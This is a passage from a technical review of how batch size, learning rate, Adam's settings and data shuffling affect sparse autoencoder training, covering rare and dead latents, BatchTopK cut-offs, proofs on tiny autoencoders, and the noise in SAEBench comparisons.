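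The prediction for large batches agrees with experiments on classifiers. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on 10 classes of about 5,000 images each and about 10,000 classes of five images each. Every update used the full dataset, so there was no sampling noise. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam made progress on both the rare and the common ones. They explain that the gradient for a rare class is proportional to its frequency, and that Adam's division cancels this factor. In the formula above, B_own/B is negligible when the batch is this large, so every latent moves by η, whatever its p.

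Kunstner and colleagues leave the interaction between rare classes and sampling noise to future work. According to the formula, small batches remove part of Adam's advantage. If two latents both have noise scales far above the batch size and their values of p differ by a factor of 1,000, their movement differs by a factor of 32 under Adam and 1,000 under SGD. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform similarly to Adam on language models when batches are small. They consider class imbalance a poor explanation of this result. The formula explains why the gap between Adam and SGD would narrow but not why it would disappear, so rare inputs are probably not the whole reason for Adam's advantage.

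### Isolated firings

The estimate η/√(Bp) fails when a latent stays silent for longer than v's memory of about 1,000 updates. By the next firing, v has lost most of its earlier content and reflects little besides the new gradient. Suppose the latent fires once in a batch, with gradient g for one of its weights. After k further updates without a firing,

m = (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏ g/B, √v = √(1 − β₂) β₂^(k/2) |g|/B

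The factor g/B cancels up to its sign. Adding up all the steps gives

total movement = η × (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) × 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂) ≈ 32η

for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The first step is 3.2η, and the rest follows over the next few dozen updates, because m fades much faster than v. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models the same process, in which Adam goes on moving a weight after its gradient has stopped, and proves that the total movement between two nonzero gradients stays bounded.

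The total movement from an isolated firing does not depend on gradient size or batch size. If the batch size increases and the learning rate stays the same, movement per token from isolated firings therefore stays constant. Raising the learning rate by the linear or square-root rule would increase it.

With η = 0.0003, 32η is about 0.0095. If each of the 768 entries of a decoder direction for GPT-2 small moves that far, the direction moves by about 0.26. Since decoder directions usually have length 1, a single token can turn one by up to 15 degrees. For a latent that fires regularly at p = 0.00001, the same calculation gives 2.3 degrees per firing at a batch size of 4,096 and 0.3 degrees at 131,072. At the same learning rate, a single, possibly unrepresentative token can therefore turn a rare latent's direction further when batches are small.

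Firings are isolated in this sense when p is below about 1/(1,000B), which is one firing in 4.1 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096 and one in 131 million at 131,072. A latent that fires this rarely at the larger batch size would nearly always count as dead under a 10-million-token window. Bussmann and colleagues used β₂ = 0.99, which shortens the memory to 100 updates. At their batch size of 4,096, firings are then isolated when the latent fires less than about once in 410,000 tokens, and each firing moves a weight by about 10η instead of 32η.

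In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) shows that the regularity of the gaps between a token's appearances matters, as well as their average length. Kar studies the output layer of a language model using κ, the average gap divided by the memory of v. When a token appears, v rises, which shrinks the update from that appearance. In batches without the token, v decays, so the small gradients pushing the other way have more effect. If the token appears at regular intervals, its predicted probability settles at 77% of its true frequency for κ = 1 and at 22% for κ = 5. With random gaps, the figure near κ = 5 was about 3% in one simulation.

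This bias does not carry over directly to SAEs, because a silent latent gets no opposing gradient from the reconstruction error. A similar bias might appear in a latent with a few strong firings that pull one way and many weak ones that pull the other, but this is an inference. In Kar's simulations, different combinations of β₂ and B with the same κ produced the same bias only up to κ of about 1. Beyond that, the randomness of the gaps also mattered. The estimate η/√(Bp), an average movement per firing, is therefore least reliable for the rarest latents.

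The closest measurements with Adam come from models that predict clicks on advertisements. In these models, each user or product has an id with its own weights, which get a gradient from the data only when the id appears in the batch. In *CowClip*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2022) raised the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192. AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell by about 0.2 percentage points under both the linear and the square-root rule. When they kept only the three most frequent ids in each field and merged the rest into a fourth, AUC fell by 0.01 percentage points under either rule. This suggests that the rare ids caused the larger drop.

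Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learning rate for rare ids should stay the same when the batch grows. They apply this to all ids with p below 1/B, whereas the calculation above supports it only for p below about 1/(1,000B) and supports the square-root rule between that value and 1/B. Their conclusion differs because they treat the gradient of a rare id as equally large in small and large batches. They kept the learning rate for the ids unchanged and reached a batch size of about 131,000 without losing accuracy. However, they also introduced a new form of gradient clipping and strengthened the penalty on large weights, so the result does not show which learning-rate rule is right without those changes.

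*Product-based Neural Networks for User Response Prediction over Multi-field Categorical Data* (2018) proposes a version of Adam that updates the running averages as usual but moves only the weights that were used in the current batch. With this version, an isolated firing would move a latent by 3.2η instead of 32η.

### What epsilon changes

When a latent fires rarely, a larger batch averages its gradient over more tokens that don't activate it, so the gradient shrinks and Adam's ε matters more. This doesn't happen to a common latent, because its √v stays near p|μ| whatever the batch size.

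Suppose every firing gives a weight a gradient of 0.001. For a latent with p = 0.00001, √v is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ at a batch size of 4,096 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ at 131,072. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ therefore shrinks Adam's steps by 17% at the smaller batch size and 43% at the larger one. With the much smaller ε that Gao and colleagues chose, the 43% reduction falls to under 5%. For a latent with p = 0.01, √v is about 10⁻⁵, so even the usual ε makes no practical difference.

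A large ε thus reduces the advantage that a larger batch otherwise gives rare latents. If ε is far larger than √v, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε, and the movement per firing falls in proportion to 1/B. *Product-based Neural Networks* also reports that ε strongly affects convergence and stability when inputs are sparse. The percentages assume a gradient of 0.001, but the actual gradient depends on the scale of the activations and how the training program normalizes the loss. A program that sums the gradients over the batch instead of averaging them would avoid the dilution.

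### Windows in updates and windows in tokens

A latent with p = 0.00001 fires about 41 times within v's memory at a batch size of 4,096 and 1,300 times at 131,072. A latent with p = 0.000001 fires only four times at the smaller batch size, so v fluctuates considerably.

A long memory can also make Adam's steps too small for the current gradients. At the larger batch size, that memory covers more than a quarter of a 500-million-token run. If gradients shrink as the SAE improves, v still contains the larger gradients from much earlier.

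Language-model experiments support matching β₂ to the batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that β₂ between 0.99 and 0.9995 substantially improved training with batches below 262,000 tokens, while 0.95 helped short runs with large batches. Marek and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raising β₂ during training improves the embeddings of rare tokens. Lowering β₂ to 0.9685 at a batch size of 131,072 keeps the half-life constant in tokens, and an isolated firing then moves a weight by about 6.6η instead of 32η.

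A latent is usually counted as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. Because this window is fixed in tokens, the batch size doesn't change the chance that a working latent fails to fire during it. That chance is 0.005% for a latent that fires on an average of one token in a million, and 37% for one that fires on an average of one in 10 million.

How far a latent can move during the window does depend on the batch size. With ordinary Adam steps of at most η = 0.0003, a weight can move by up to 0.73 in the window's 2,441 updates at a batch size of 4,096, but by only 0.023 in the 76 updates at 131,072. A typical entry of a unit-length direction with 768 entries has a magnitude of about 0.036. At the same learning rate, AuxK, the extra loss for dead latents, could therefore rebuild a latent completely within 10 million tokens at the smaller batch size but not at the larger one. A healthy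 latent can also drift away from its feature after fewer tokens at the smaller batch size.

Batch size also affects Adam's state when a latent comes to count as dead. By then v has fallen to 9% of its earlier value at the smaller batch size, after 2,441 updates without the latent firing, but is still at 93% at the larger batch size, after only 76. If the first gradients from AuxK are about as large as the latent's earlier gradients, they therefore produce larger steps at the smaller batch size.

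Some training code counts the window in batches instead of tokens, so the definition of a dead latent depends on the batch size. With a window of five batches, a latent with p = 0.00001 would count as dead 81% of the time at a batch size of 4,096 and 0.1% of the time at 131,072.

### Batch size inside BatchTopK

In most SAEs, the batch size affects a latent only through the gradient. In BatchTopK, it can also affect whether the latent fires, because BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens, which sets a common cut-off. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference from TopK using constrained optimization, where TopK has a separate multiplier for each token's sparsity constraint and BatchTopK has one multiplier per batch.

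A larger batch contains more activations, but BatchTopK keeps proportionally more of them, so the average cut-off should barely change. The cut-off does vary less from batch to batch. Suppose that, under a fixed cut-off, the number of active latents per token has a mean of k and a standard deviation of k. The total for a batch of B independent tokens then has a standard deviation equal to 1/√B of its mean, which is 1.6% for 4,096 tokens and 0.3% for 131,072. BatchTopK moves its cut-off just enough to cancel this variation, so at either batch size only activations very close to the cut-off would fire in one batch and not in another.

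The variation would be larger if tokens in a batch were correlated. Bussmann and colleagues split their text into sequences of at most 128 tokens. If a program filled a batch of 4,096 tokens with 32 full-length sequences, and all tokens in a sequence had the same number of active latents, the batch would contain only 32 independent draws. The variation would then be 18%, compared with 3% for a batch of 131,072 tokens filled the same way. Thorough shuffling removes most of this effect.

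Bussmann and colleagues estimate the fixed threshold used after training by averaging the smallest positive activation that survives in each of several batches. Averaging removes most of the variation between batches, so the threshold should depend little on B. A rare latent would fire at a different rate after training mainly if its activations cluster near the threshold.

Even a small dependence on the rest of the batch is inconvenient for analysis, because BatchTopK can activate different latents for the same token in different batches. To get reproducible counts of which latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) calibrated a separate threshold for each latent on 5 million tokens, so that the latent's firing rate matched its rate under BatchTopK.

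In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a different concern, that rare latents with very large activations displace more common but weaker ones from the shared pool. They call this an "activation lottery". They trained SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M and made only latents with high scores across the batch eligible for the pool. Two of their scoring rules produced two to three times as many latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, with comparable reconstruction. This is consistent with the concern, but the scoring rules favor frequently active latents by design. A test on synthetic data with known features could have settled this, but the modified SAEs did not train properly on that data.

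The BatchTopK paper leaves the effect of batch size open. *MetaSAEs* and Oozeer and colleagues both deal with the shared pool, but neither compares batch sizes. By the calculation, the cut-off itself should make little difference between batches of 4,096 and 131,072 well-shuffled tokens, and its variation would reach 10% only at a batch size of about 100.

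## What has been proved about batch size in very small autoencoders

The calculations above show how fast a latent moves, but not where it ends up. Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* that, for one very small autoencoder, using the full dataset for every training step leads to a different solution from using any smaller batch, although both solutions have the lowest possible loss.

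### One latent and perpendicular data

The autoencoder has a single latent with tied weights, which means that one direction w both detects and reconstructs. It has no bias and no sparsity penalty. For an input x, the output is

x̂ = φ(wᵀx)w

where φ is either ReLU or the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The dataset consists of m vectors a₁, …, a_m of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The loss is half the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the dataset. Each data point thus contains exactly one feature, and the features don't overlap.

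Training uses plain SGD with a constant learning rate η of at most 1/5, from a starting point w₀ shorter than 1. For the identity version, the proof gives two outcomes:

- With the full dataset in every batch, w converges to w₀ projected onto the space spanned by the data and rescaled to length 1.
- With any smaller batch size, w converges with probability 1 to a single data point aᵢ or its negative −aᵢ, whichever has a positive correlation with w₀.

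With ReLU, only the data points that correlate positively with the initial weights w₀ affect the learned weights. The weights converge to a combination of these points in full-batch training, but to just one of them with smaller batches.

In a high-dimensional space with many data points, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every data point. The full-batch solution therefore stays close to its random start and resembles no particular data point, while the small-batch solution matches one data point exactly. In an SAE, the full-batch solution would correspond to a latent that mixes many features, and the small-batch solution to a latent that represents one.

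### The case of two data points

In their preprint, Ghosh, Ha and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and w₀ = (0.1, 0.08). The length of w₀ is 0.128, so full-batch training ends at w₀/0.128, or about (0.78, 0.62). SGD with one data point per batch ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Their plot uses η = 1/4, slightly above the theorem's limit, but shows the same two outcomes.

With ReLU, every point on the quarter circle between the two axes has the same average loss.

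| Solution | Loss on a₁ | Loss on a₂ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 0.62) | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The solutions differ in the gradients of the individual data points. At the blend, (0.78, 0.62), each data point has a gradient of length 0.49, and the two gradients cancel only if both points are in the batch. At (1, 0), both gradients are zero because the latent reconstructs a₁ perfectly and does not respond to a₂. SGD with one data point per batch can therefore converge to a solution on an axis but not to the blend.

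### Why the largest correlation wins

The proof follows the correlations cᵢ = wᵀaᵢ. Let u be the sum of cᵢ² over the data points in the batch. One update multiplies cᵢ by

1 + η(2 − u − |w|²) if aᵢ is in the batch

1 − ηu if it is not

Each step of full-batch training multiplies every correlation by the same factor, so the ratio c₁/c₂ stays at its initial value of 1.25. Sampling can change this ratio. With η = 0.2 and one data point per batch, drawing a₁ first gives w = (0.139, 0.080) and raises the ratio to 1.75. Drawing a₂ first gives w = (0.100, 0.112) and lowers it to 0.89, so a single draw can reverse which correlation is larger.

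Ghosh and colleagues then show that one correlation eventually dominates the others. They define R as the logarithm of the ratio between the largest correlation and the sum of the others, ignoring signs. Once one correlation is close to 1, drawing its data point multiplies the others by 1 − η, while drawing another data point multiplies that point's correlation by about 1 + η. In the two-point example with η = 0.2, R rises by 0.223 in the first case and falls by 0.182 in the second. Both draws are equally likely, so R rises by 0.02 per update on average. A theorem about random walks then implies that R grows without limit, which leaves only one correlation.

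Ghosh and colleagues also prove that strictly alternating between two data points, beginning with the one that correlates more strongly with w₀, leads to that data point. The result in this case comes from using only part of the data in each update and doesn't require randomness.

### Sharper solutions from smaller batches

Researchers commonly believe that small batches lead to flatter minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, and that flatter minima generalize better. The ReLU autoencoder is a counterexample if flatness means a small trace of the Hessian. The largest curvature is 4/m for both kinds of solution, but the trace is larger for the small-batch solution by (s − 1)/(2m), where s is the number of data points that correlate positively with w₀. For a random start and large m, this difference is about 1/4. (The preprint gives 1/2, which does not follow from its own formulas.)

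In the two-point example, the trace is 2.25 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0.78, 0.62). The extra curvature at (1, 0) comes only from tilting w away from a₂, which harms the reconstruction of a₁ without improving that of a₂. Tilting w toward a₂ does not increase the loss, because the latent reconstructs a₂ better as it reconstructs a₁ worse.

Gradient variance describes this case better than flatness does. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) shows that sampling noise in SGD with momentum acts on average like a penalty on this variance, whose strength is proportional to η/B. The variance is 0.24 at the blend and zero on the axes, so such a penalty would favor the axes even though they are sharper. Ghosh and colleagues use no momentum, so applying this result to their case is an inference.

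Cattaneo and Shigida predict that the effect of Adam's β₂ on sharpness reverses at a batch size close to the simplified noise scale. A larger β₂ favors sharper solutions when batches are large, but can counteract the tendency toward sharpness when they are small. Their experiments with language models support the prediction. They did not examine features, and a flat minimum need not have interpretable latents.

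### Does the theorem apply to sparse autoencoders?

The theorem distinguishes only between a batch containing the full dataset and any smaller batch. In a run on 500 million tokens, a batch of 131,072 is 0.026% of the data, so it counts as a smaller batch, as does one of 4,096. The theorem gives the same kind of limit for both and does not rank them.

They could still approach the limit at different rates. For large R, the proof gives a lower bound of η²B(m − B)²/(2m(m − 1)²) on the average rise in R per update. (The preprint has η instead of η² here, but the derivation gives η².) The bound is zero when B = m. It initially grows with B, but only because Ghosh and colleagues sum the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. With averaged gradients and an unchanged learning rate, raising the batch size from 4,096 to 131,072 makes the bound about 32 times smaller per update and 1,000 times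 smaller per token. These are lower bounds, so the actual rates may differ by other factors.

A calculation that goes beyond the theorem suggests that the rate could matter in practice. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ each make up half of a long stream of tokens, and that the latent has already reached (0.78, 0.62). With averaged gradients, each update changes the logarithm of c₁/c₂ by a random amount with variance η²/B. At η = 0.2 and a batch size of 4,096, the total change over 500 million tokens has a standard deviation of 1.1, enough to change the ratio by a factor of 3. At a batch size of 131,072, the standard deviation is 0.034, or a change of about 3% in the ratio. The smaller batch size would therefore usually have moved the latent well away from the blend, while the larger one would barely have moved it.

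This depends on an exact tie between the two features. If a₁ makes up 51% of the tokens and a₂ 49%, the average gradient favors a₁. At η = 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio then rises by about 0.004 per update, or 15 over the 3,800 updates at the larger batch size. Training would end at a₁ with either batch size or with the full batch. Noise therefore decides the outcome only when two solutions are almost equally good, but features in real text differ widely in frequency.

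Additional latents can also remove ties. In the two-point example, adding a second latent allows one latent per data point, which lowers the loss from 0.25 to zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves more generally that if the SAE is wide enough and the data are so sparse that two features almost never occur together, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the latents and any unused ones. Real activations are not that sparse, and a sparsity penalty can favor some solutions over others, including ones with absorption. Ghosh and colleagues leave autoencoders with several latents and more general sparse data to future work.

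### Noise that removes or duplicates units

Other proofs deal more directly with dead units, but not in SAEs. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) examines states that SGD can't leave once it enters them. In one such state, all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero. In another, two units have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical.

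Noise can pull a network into these states because the noise shrinks as the network approaches them. If a weight alternately rises and falls by 50%, each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the average percentage change is zero. Suppose the loss makes a small weight grow at rate μ, and noise causes random proportional changes in it with variance ζ² per unit of time. The logarithm of the weight then drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2, so the weight collapses to zero if ζ² exceeds 2μ, even when a nonzero weight would give a lower loss. Since ζ² is proportional to η/B, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes collapse more likely.

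This proof applies to the SDE approximation of SGD, and measurements support only its prediction about learning rate. In two image classifiers, higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, but Chen and colleagues found that changing the batch size had complex effects.

An SAE that keeps its decoder columns at length 1 can't have all its weights at zero. It can have identical latents, but Adam keeps them identical only if its running averages for them also match. These duplicates aren't a form of feature splitting, because they respond to the same inputs.

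Dead latents in SAEs more closely resemble the dead units in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), which have nonzero weights but no longer respond to any input. Gradient noise can push an active ReLU unit into this state, but it can't push the unit back, because a dead unit gets no gradient. To test this explanation, the researchers trained small classifiers on 10,000 images of digits, using only the noisy part of the SGD gradient. About as many units died as under ordinary SGD. Far fewer died with Gaussian noise, which also changes the weights of dead units. Smaller batches or higher learning rates increased the share of dead units.

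SAE latents can get stuck in the same way, and they may be harder to revive than units in a classifier, where earlier layers keep changing and can reactivate a unit. An SAE's inputs come from a fixed model, so reviving a dead latent depends on changes in b_pre, weaker competition if the SAE uses TopK, or an extra loss such as AuxK. Adam also keeps moving a latent for a few dozen updates after it last fires, which could revive it or push it further from firing. Smaller batches are predicted to produce more dead latents in SAEs at the same learning rate, but this is an inference from classifiers.

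Proofs that rely on noisy or irrelevant data apply less well to SAEs. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that units die when a network trains on purely random labels, and that the learning rate determines which ones. An SAE's target is its own input, which is not random. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, prove for linear networks that SGD shrinks first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs faster than full-batch training does, by a term proportional to η²/B. They suggest that smaller batches make features more interpretable. But they call an input direction irrelevant if it is uncorrelated with the target. Since an autoencoder's target is its input, only a direction in which the data never vary is irrelevant, and the theorem predicts no shrinkage there.

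### Learning rate and Adam

In the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues, any learning rate below the limit gives the same full-batch solution, but in some other small models the learning rate affects the solution. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analyze networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. They show that training approximately selects the solution with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values, and they calculate how the learning rate affects that choice.

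With Adam, even the full-batch half of the theorem fails. In the two-point example, the full-batch gradient increases both correlations until the latent reaches length 1, and Adam moves both by about η per update. A latent that starts at (0.1, 0.08) would therefore arrive near (0.72, 0.70) instead of (0.78, 0.62).

In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) prove that batch size can change the solution Adam reaches when training a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. SGD converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest data points, whatever the batch size. Full-batch Adam maximizes the margin relative to the largest single weight, but on a specially constructed family of datasets, Adam with one example per update converges to the same boundary as SGD.

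The difference arises because sampling noise enters Adam's running average of squared gradients. The same happens in an SAE, so batch size could affect the dictionary this way too. But Baek and colleagues compare only a batch size of one with full-dataset batches, set ε to zero and let the learning rate fall toward zero.

A proof also exists for SAEs with many latents, but it covers a different training method. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires, and proves that this recovers every feature if the data are sparse mixtures that meet certain conditions. The proof does not cover the ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU recipes trained with Adam.

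## Experiments that vary batch size, learning rate or optimizer

The proofs cover autoencoders far simpler than the ones people use, and the calculations for rare latents ignore competition between latents. Experiments on full-sized SAEs avoid both problems, but changing one training setting usually changes several other things. Most published experiments also compare losses rather than the latents themselves.

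### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If two SAEs trained with different batch sizes end up with different numbers of dead latents, at least five differences other than batch size could explain the result.

The amount of training can confound comparisons between batch sizes. With the same token budget, the SAE with the larger batch gets fewer updates and may be undertrained. Training both SAEs until the loss stops falling rules this out but takes more compute.

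Each batch size also needs its own search for the best learning rate, and the search runs should use the same stopping rule as the runs being compared. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for reaching a low loss with limited compute. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sweep from 0.00001 to 0.001 that kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. This is a sensible default, but the rate with the lowest error may not produce the fewest dead latents, so a study of dead latents should report the whole sweep.

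The two SAEs being compared also need to have the same L0. More latents fire on each input in an SAE with a higher L0, and fewer may die for that reason alone. TopK and BatchTopK match L0 by design, but with ReLU or JumpReLU the researcher has to adjust the sparsity penalty until the L0 values match.

Both SAEs also need the same definition of a dead latent, with the window measured in tokens. The sweep just described used a window of 256,000 examples instead of the common 10 million tokens. A working latent that fires on one token in a million has a 77% chance of being counted as dead with the shorter window and almost no chance with the longer one.

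The last difference is the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports dead-latent counts for SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on synthetic data with three seeds per method. BatchTopK left 178, 217 and 206 dead latents. A method that combined a different encoder with Adam left 0, 0 and 291. If these spreads are typical, the smallest difference that a comparison with three seeds per batch size could reliably detect is about 46 dead latents for BatchTopK and about 380 for the other method. Seeds also change which features the latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of eight others.

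### How small a difference benchmarks can detect

Dead latents and L0 are simple counts, but researchers judge the quality of latents with benchmarks, which add noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation seed. If the five scores have standard deviation s, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

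| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | How well five latents predict a property of a text, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | How well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | How well one latent predicts a property, over 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
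| RAVEL, cause score | Whether changing latents changes the intended fact in the model's output | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing a concept's latents harms detection of that concept more than of others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds don't include noise from training. To measure it, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, differing in a single setting, with three seeds each for 300 million tokens. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant ranked first for each seed.

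Changing the batch size might well have an effect as small as the differences between these variants. Most benchmarks would then fail to detect it, and comparing a single run at each batch size could easily give the wrong direction for the effect. Chanin left out SAEBench's absorption metric because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality, so the audit gives no threshold for judging a difference in absorption.

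### Batch size

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to convergence at different batch sizes. The final loss was nearly the same at each batch size if they set the other hyperparameters appropriately, but the loss at a fixed amount of compute depended substantially on batch size. This agrees with the theory of the critical batch size.

As a comparison of losses, Gao and colleagues' experiment meets most of the criteria. They train to convergence, adjust the other settings and, with TopK, can hold L0 fixed. But for this experiment they report only the loss, not dead latents, splitting or absorption. Equal loss does not guarantee that those are equal too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

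Their recipe could also hide an effect of batch size on latents. It includes AuxK, an extra loss that they say eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training. If one batch size killed more latents than another, AuxK might revive them before they were counted. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a similar loss with small batches of 4,096, and at most 3 of an SAE's 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. Gao and colleagues also keep a running average of the weights, with a memory of about 1,000 updates. Averaging removes some of the effect of gradient noise, which is greatest with small batches.

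In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors went further and said that, with tuned settings, the loss falls about as fast per token at a batch size of 131,072 as at 4,096. If so, the theory implies that both are well below the critical batch size for these SAEs. The claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that batch size substantially affects the loss at fixed compute, unless the remark refers to other batch sizes or to larger models.

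*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives less detailed evidence for the same conclusion. Its SAEs were trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, in batches of 1,024. With appropriate settings, batch size had little effect on their performance. Only the SAEs with k = 16 developed dead latents during training, and all of those latents had recovered by the end.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, compared batch sizes by SAEBench scores instead of loss. Karvonen took TopK SAEs that others had trained, with about 65,000 latents each, and fine-tuned them for 25 million tokens in batches of either 2 or 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The fine-tuning loss combined reconstruction error with a measure of how much the language model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The differences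 in SAEBench scores between the two batch sizes were minor and insignificant.

This is weak evidence about how latents form, because the latents existed before fine-tuning began. Karvonen's usual fine-tuning schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.00005 and falls linearly to zero. With ordinary Adam steps, a weight can move by at most 0.31 over the 12,200 updates with 2 sequences per batch, and 0.019 over the 760 updates with 32. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, a typical entry of a unit-length decoder direction has a magnitude of about 0.021. The larger batch therefore left little room to change the dictionary, whatever the effect of its lower noise. Many SAEBench scores are also too noisy to reveal a small difference.

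No published study seems to have measured dead latents, feature splitting or absorption at several batch sizes. An experiment with two batch sizes, five learning rates and three seeds would take 30 runs. At 500 million tokens each, the runs would use 15 billion tokens in total, less than half of what Gao and colleagues used for their widest SAE.

### Shuffled and correlated tokens

Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so a batch drawn from a few texts can contain less information than a batch of the same size drawn from many. Most programs therefore collect activations from many texts in a buffer and shuffle them before training. Without shuffling, a batch consists of a few long runs of related tokens. In the extreme case, a batch with 64 copies of the same data has a gradient as noisy as that of a batch 64 times smaller, but takes as much computation as a batch of the same size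 without duplicates.

A standard formula for clustered samples covers the cases in between. If each sequence contributes T tokens, and the gradients of two tokens from the same sequence have correlation ρ, then the batch is as noisy as one with

B_eff = B/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. The two values of ρ below are examples, not measurements.

| Batch size | Tokens per sequence | Sequences | B_eff at ρ = 0.01 | B_eff at ρ = 0.1 |
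|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128 | 32 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2 | 190 | 20 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 2,048 | 80,400 | 18,000 |
| 131,072 | 2,048 | 64 | 6,100 | 640 |

In the online discussion, one participant doubted that, at the larger batch size of 131,072 tokens, blocks of consecutive text would be much less efficient than tokens drawn at random. The paper's author, citing preliminary experiments and intuition, gave an 80% chance that the blocks would be much less efficient, even with the best settings for each. According to the formula, the difference depends on ρ. With the earlier example's noise scale of 32,768 tokens, a shuffled batch of 131,072 tokens achieves 80% of the largest possible gain per update. An unshuffled batch of the same size, made of 64-token blocks, would achieve 71% at ρ = 0.01 and 35% at ρ = 0.1.

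Direct tests of shuffling have given conflicting results. In 2023 runs on a one-layer language model, with batches of 4,096 tokens and sequences of 128, three SAEs trained without shuffling gave a better tradeoff between L0 and the language model's loss than those trained with it. The person who ran the experiments was surprised and did not recommend giving up shuffling. Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Gated SAE variant, found shuffling important when training on Pythia-2.8B with sequences of 2,048 tokens, also in batches of 4,096.

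Sequence length may explain the disagreement. An unshuffled batch contained 32 sequences in the one-layer runs but would have contained two in the later work, making its effective size about nine times smaller than in the one-layer runs at ρ = 0.01. The larger model may also carry more information about the text as a whole, which would raise ρ. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the sequence length while keeping the model fixed.

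End-to-end SAEs train throughout on a loss that includes the language model's predictions, which requires intact sequences, so their training data can't be shuffled by token. In the only comparison here that mentions absorption, Karvonen found that these SAEs scored notably worse than conventional ones on absorption and several other tests, although both affected the language model's loss similarly. Scores on two tests also fell somewhat during the short fine-tuning. Karvonen suspects that correlated tokens are the cause and suggests that much larger batches might help, but leaves a sweep of batch sizes to future work. However, the conventional SAEs in the end-to-end comparison received the same data in the same order, so correlated tokens alone cannot explain the gap between the two types, although end-to-end training might be more sensitive to them.

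### Learning rate

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. Going from 16,384 latents to about a million lowers this limit by a factor of eight. This complicates the study of feature splitting, which researchers usually observe by comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one. If researchers train both at the same learning rate, the wide dictionary is closer to instability, which could cause some of the difference between them.

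Gao and colleagues also report anecdotally that an SAE had fewer dead latents after they lowered its learning rate from the one suited to limited compute. That rate is about four times the best rate for convergence, so latents may have been dying because the steps were too large. But the SAE also kept training while the rate fell, which gave AuxK more time to revive latents. Training for the same number of additional tokens at the old rate would separate the two explanations.

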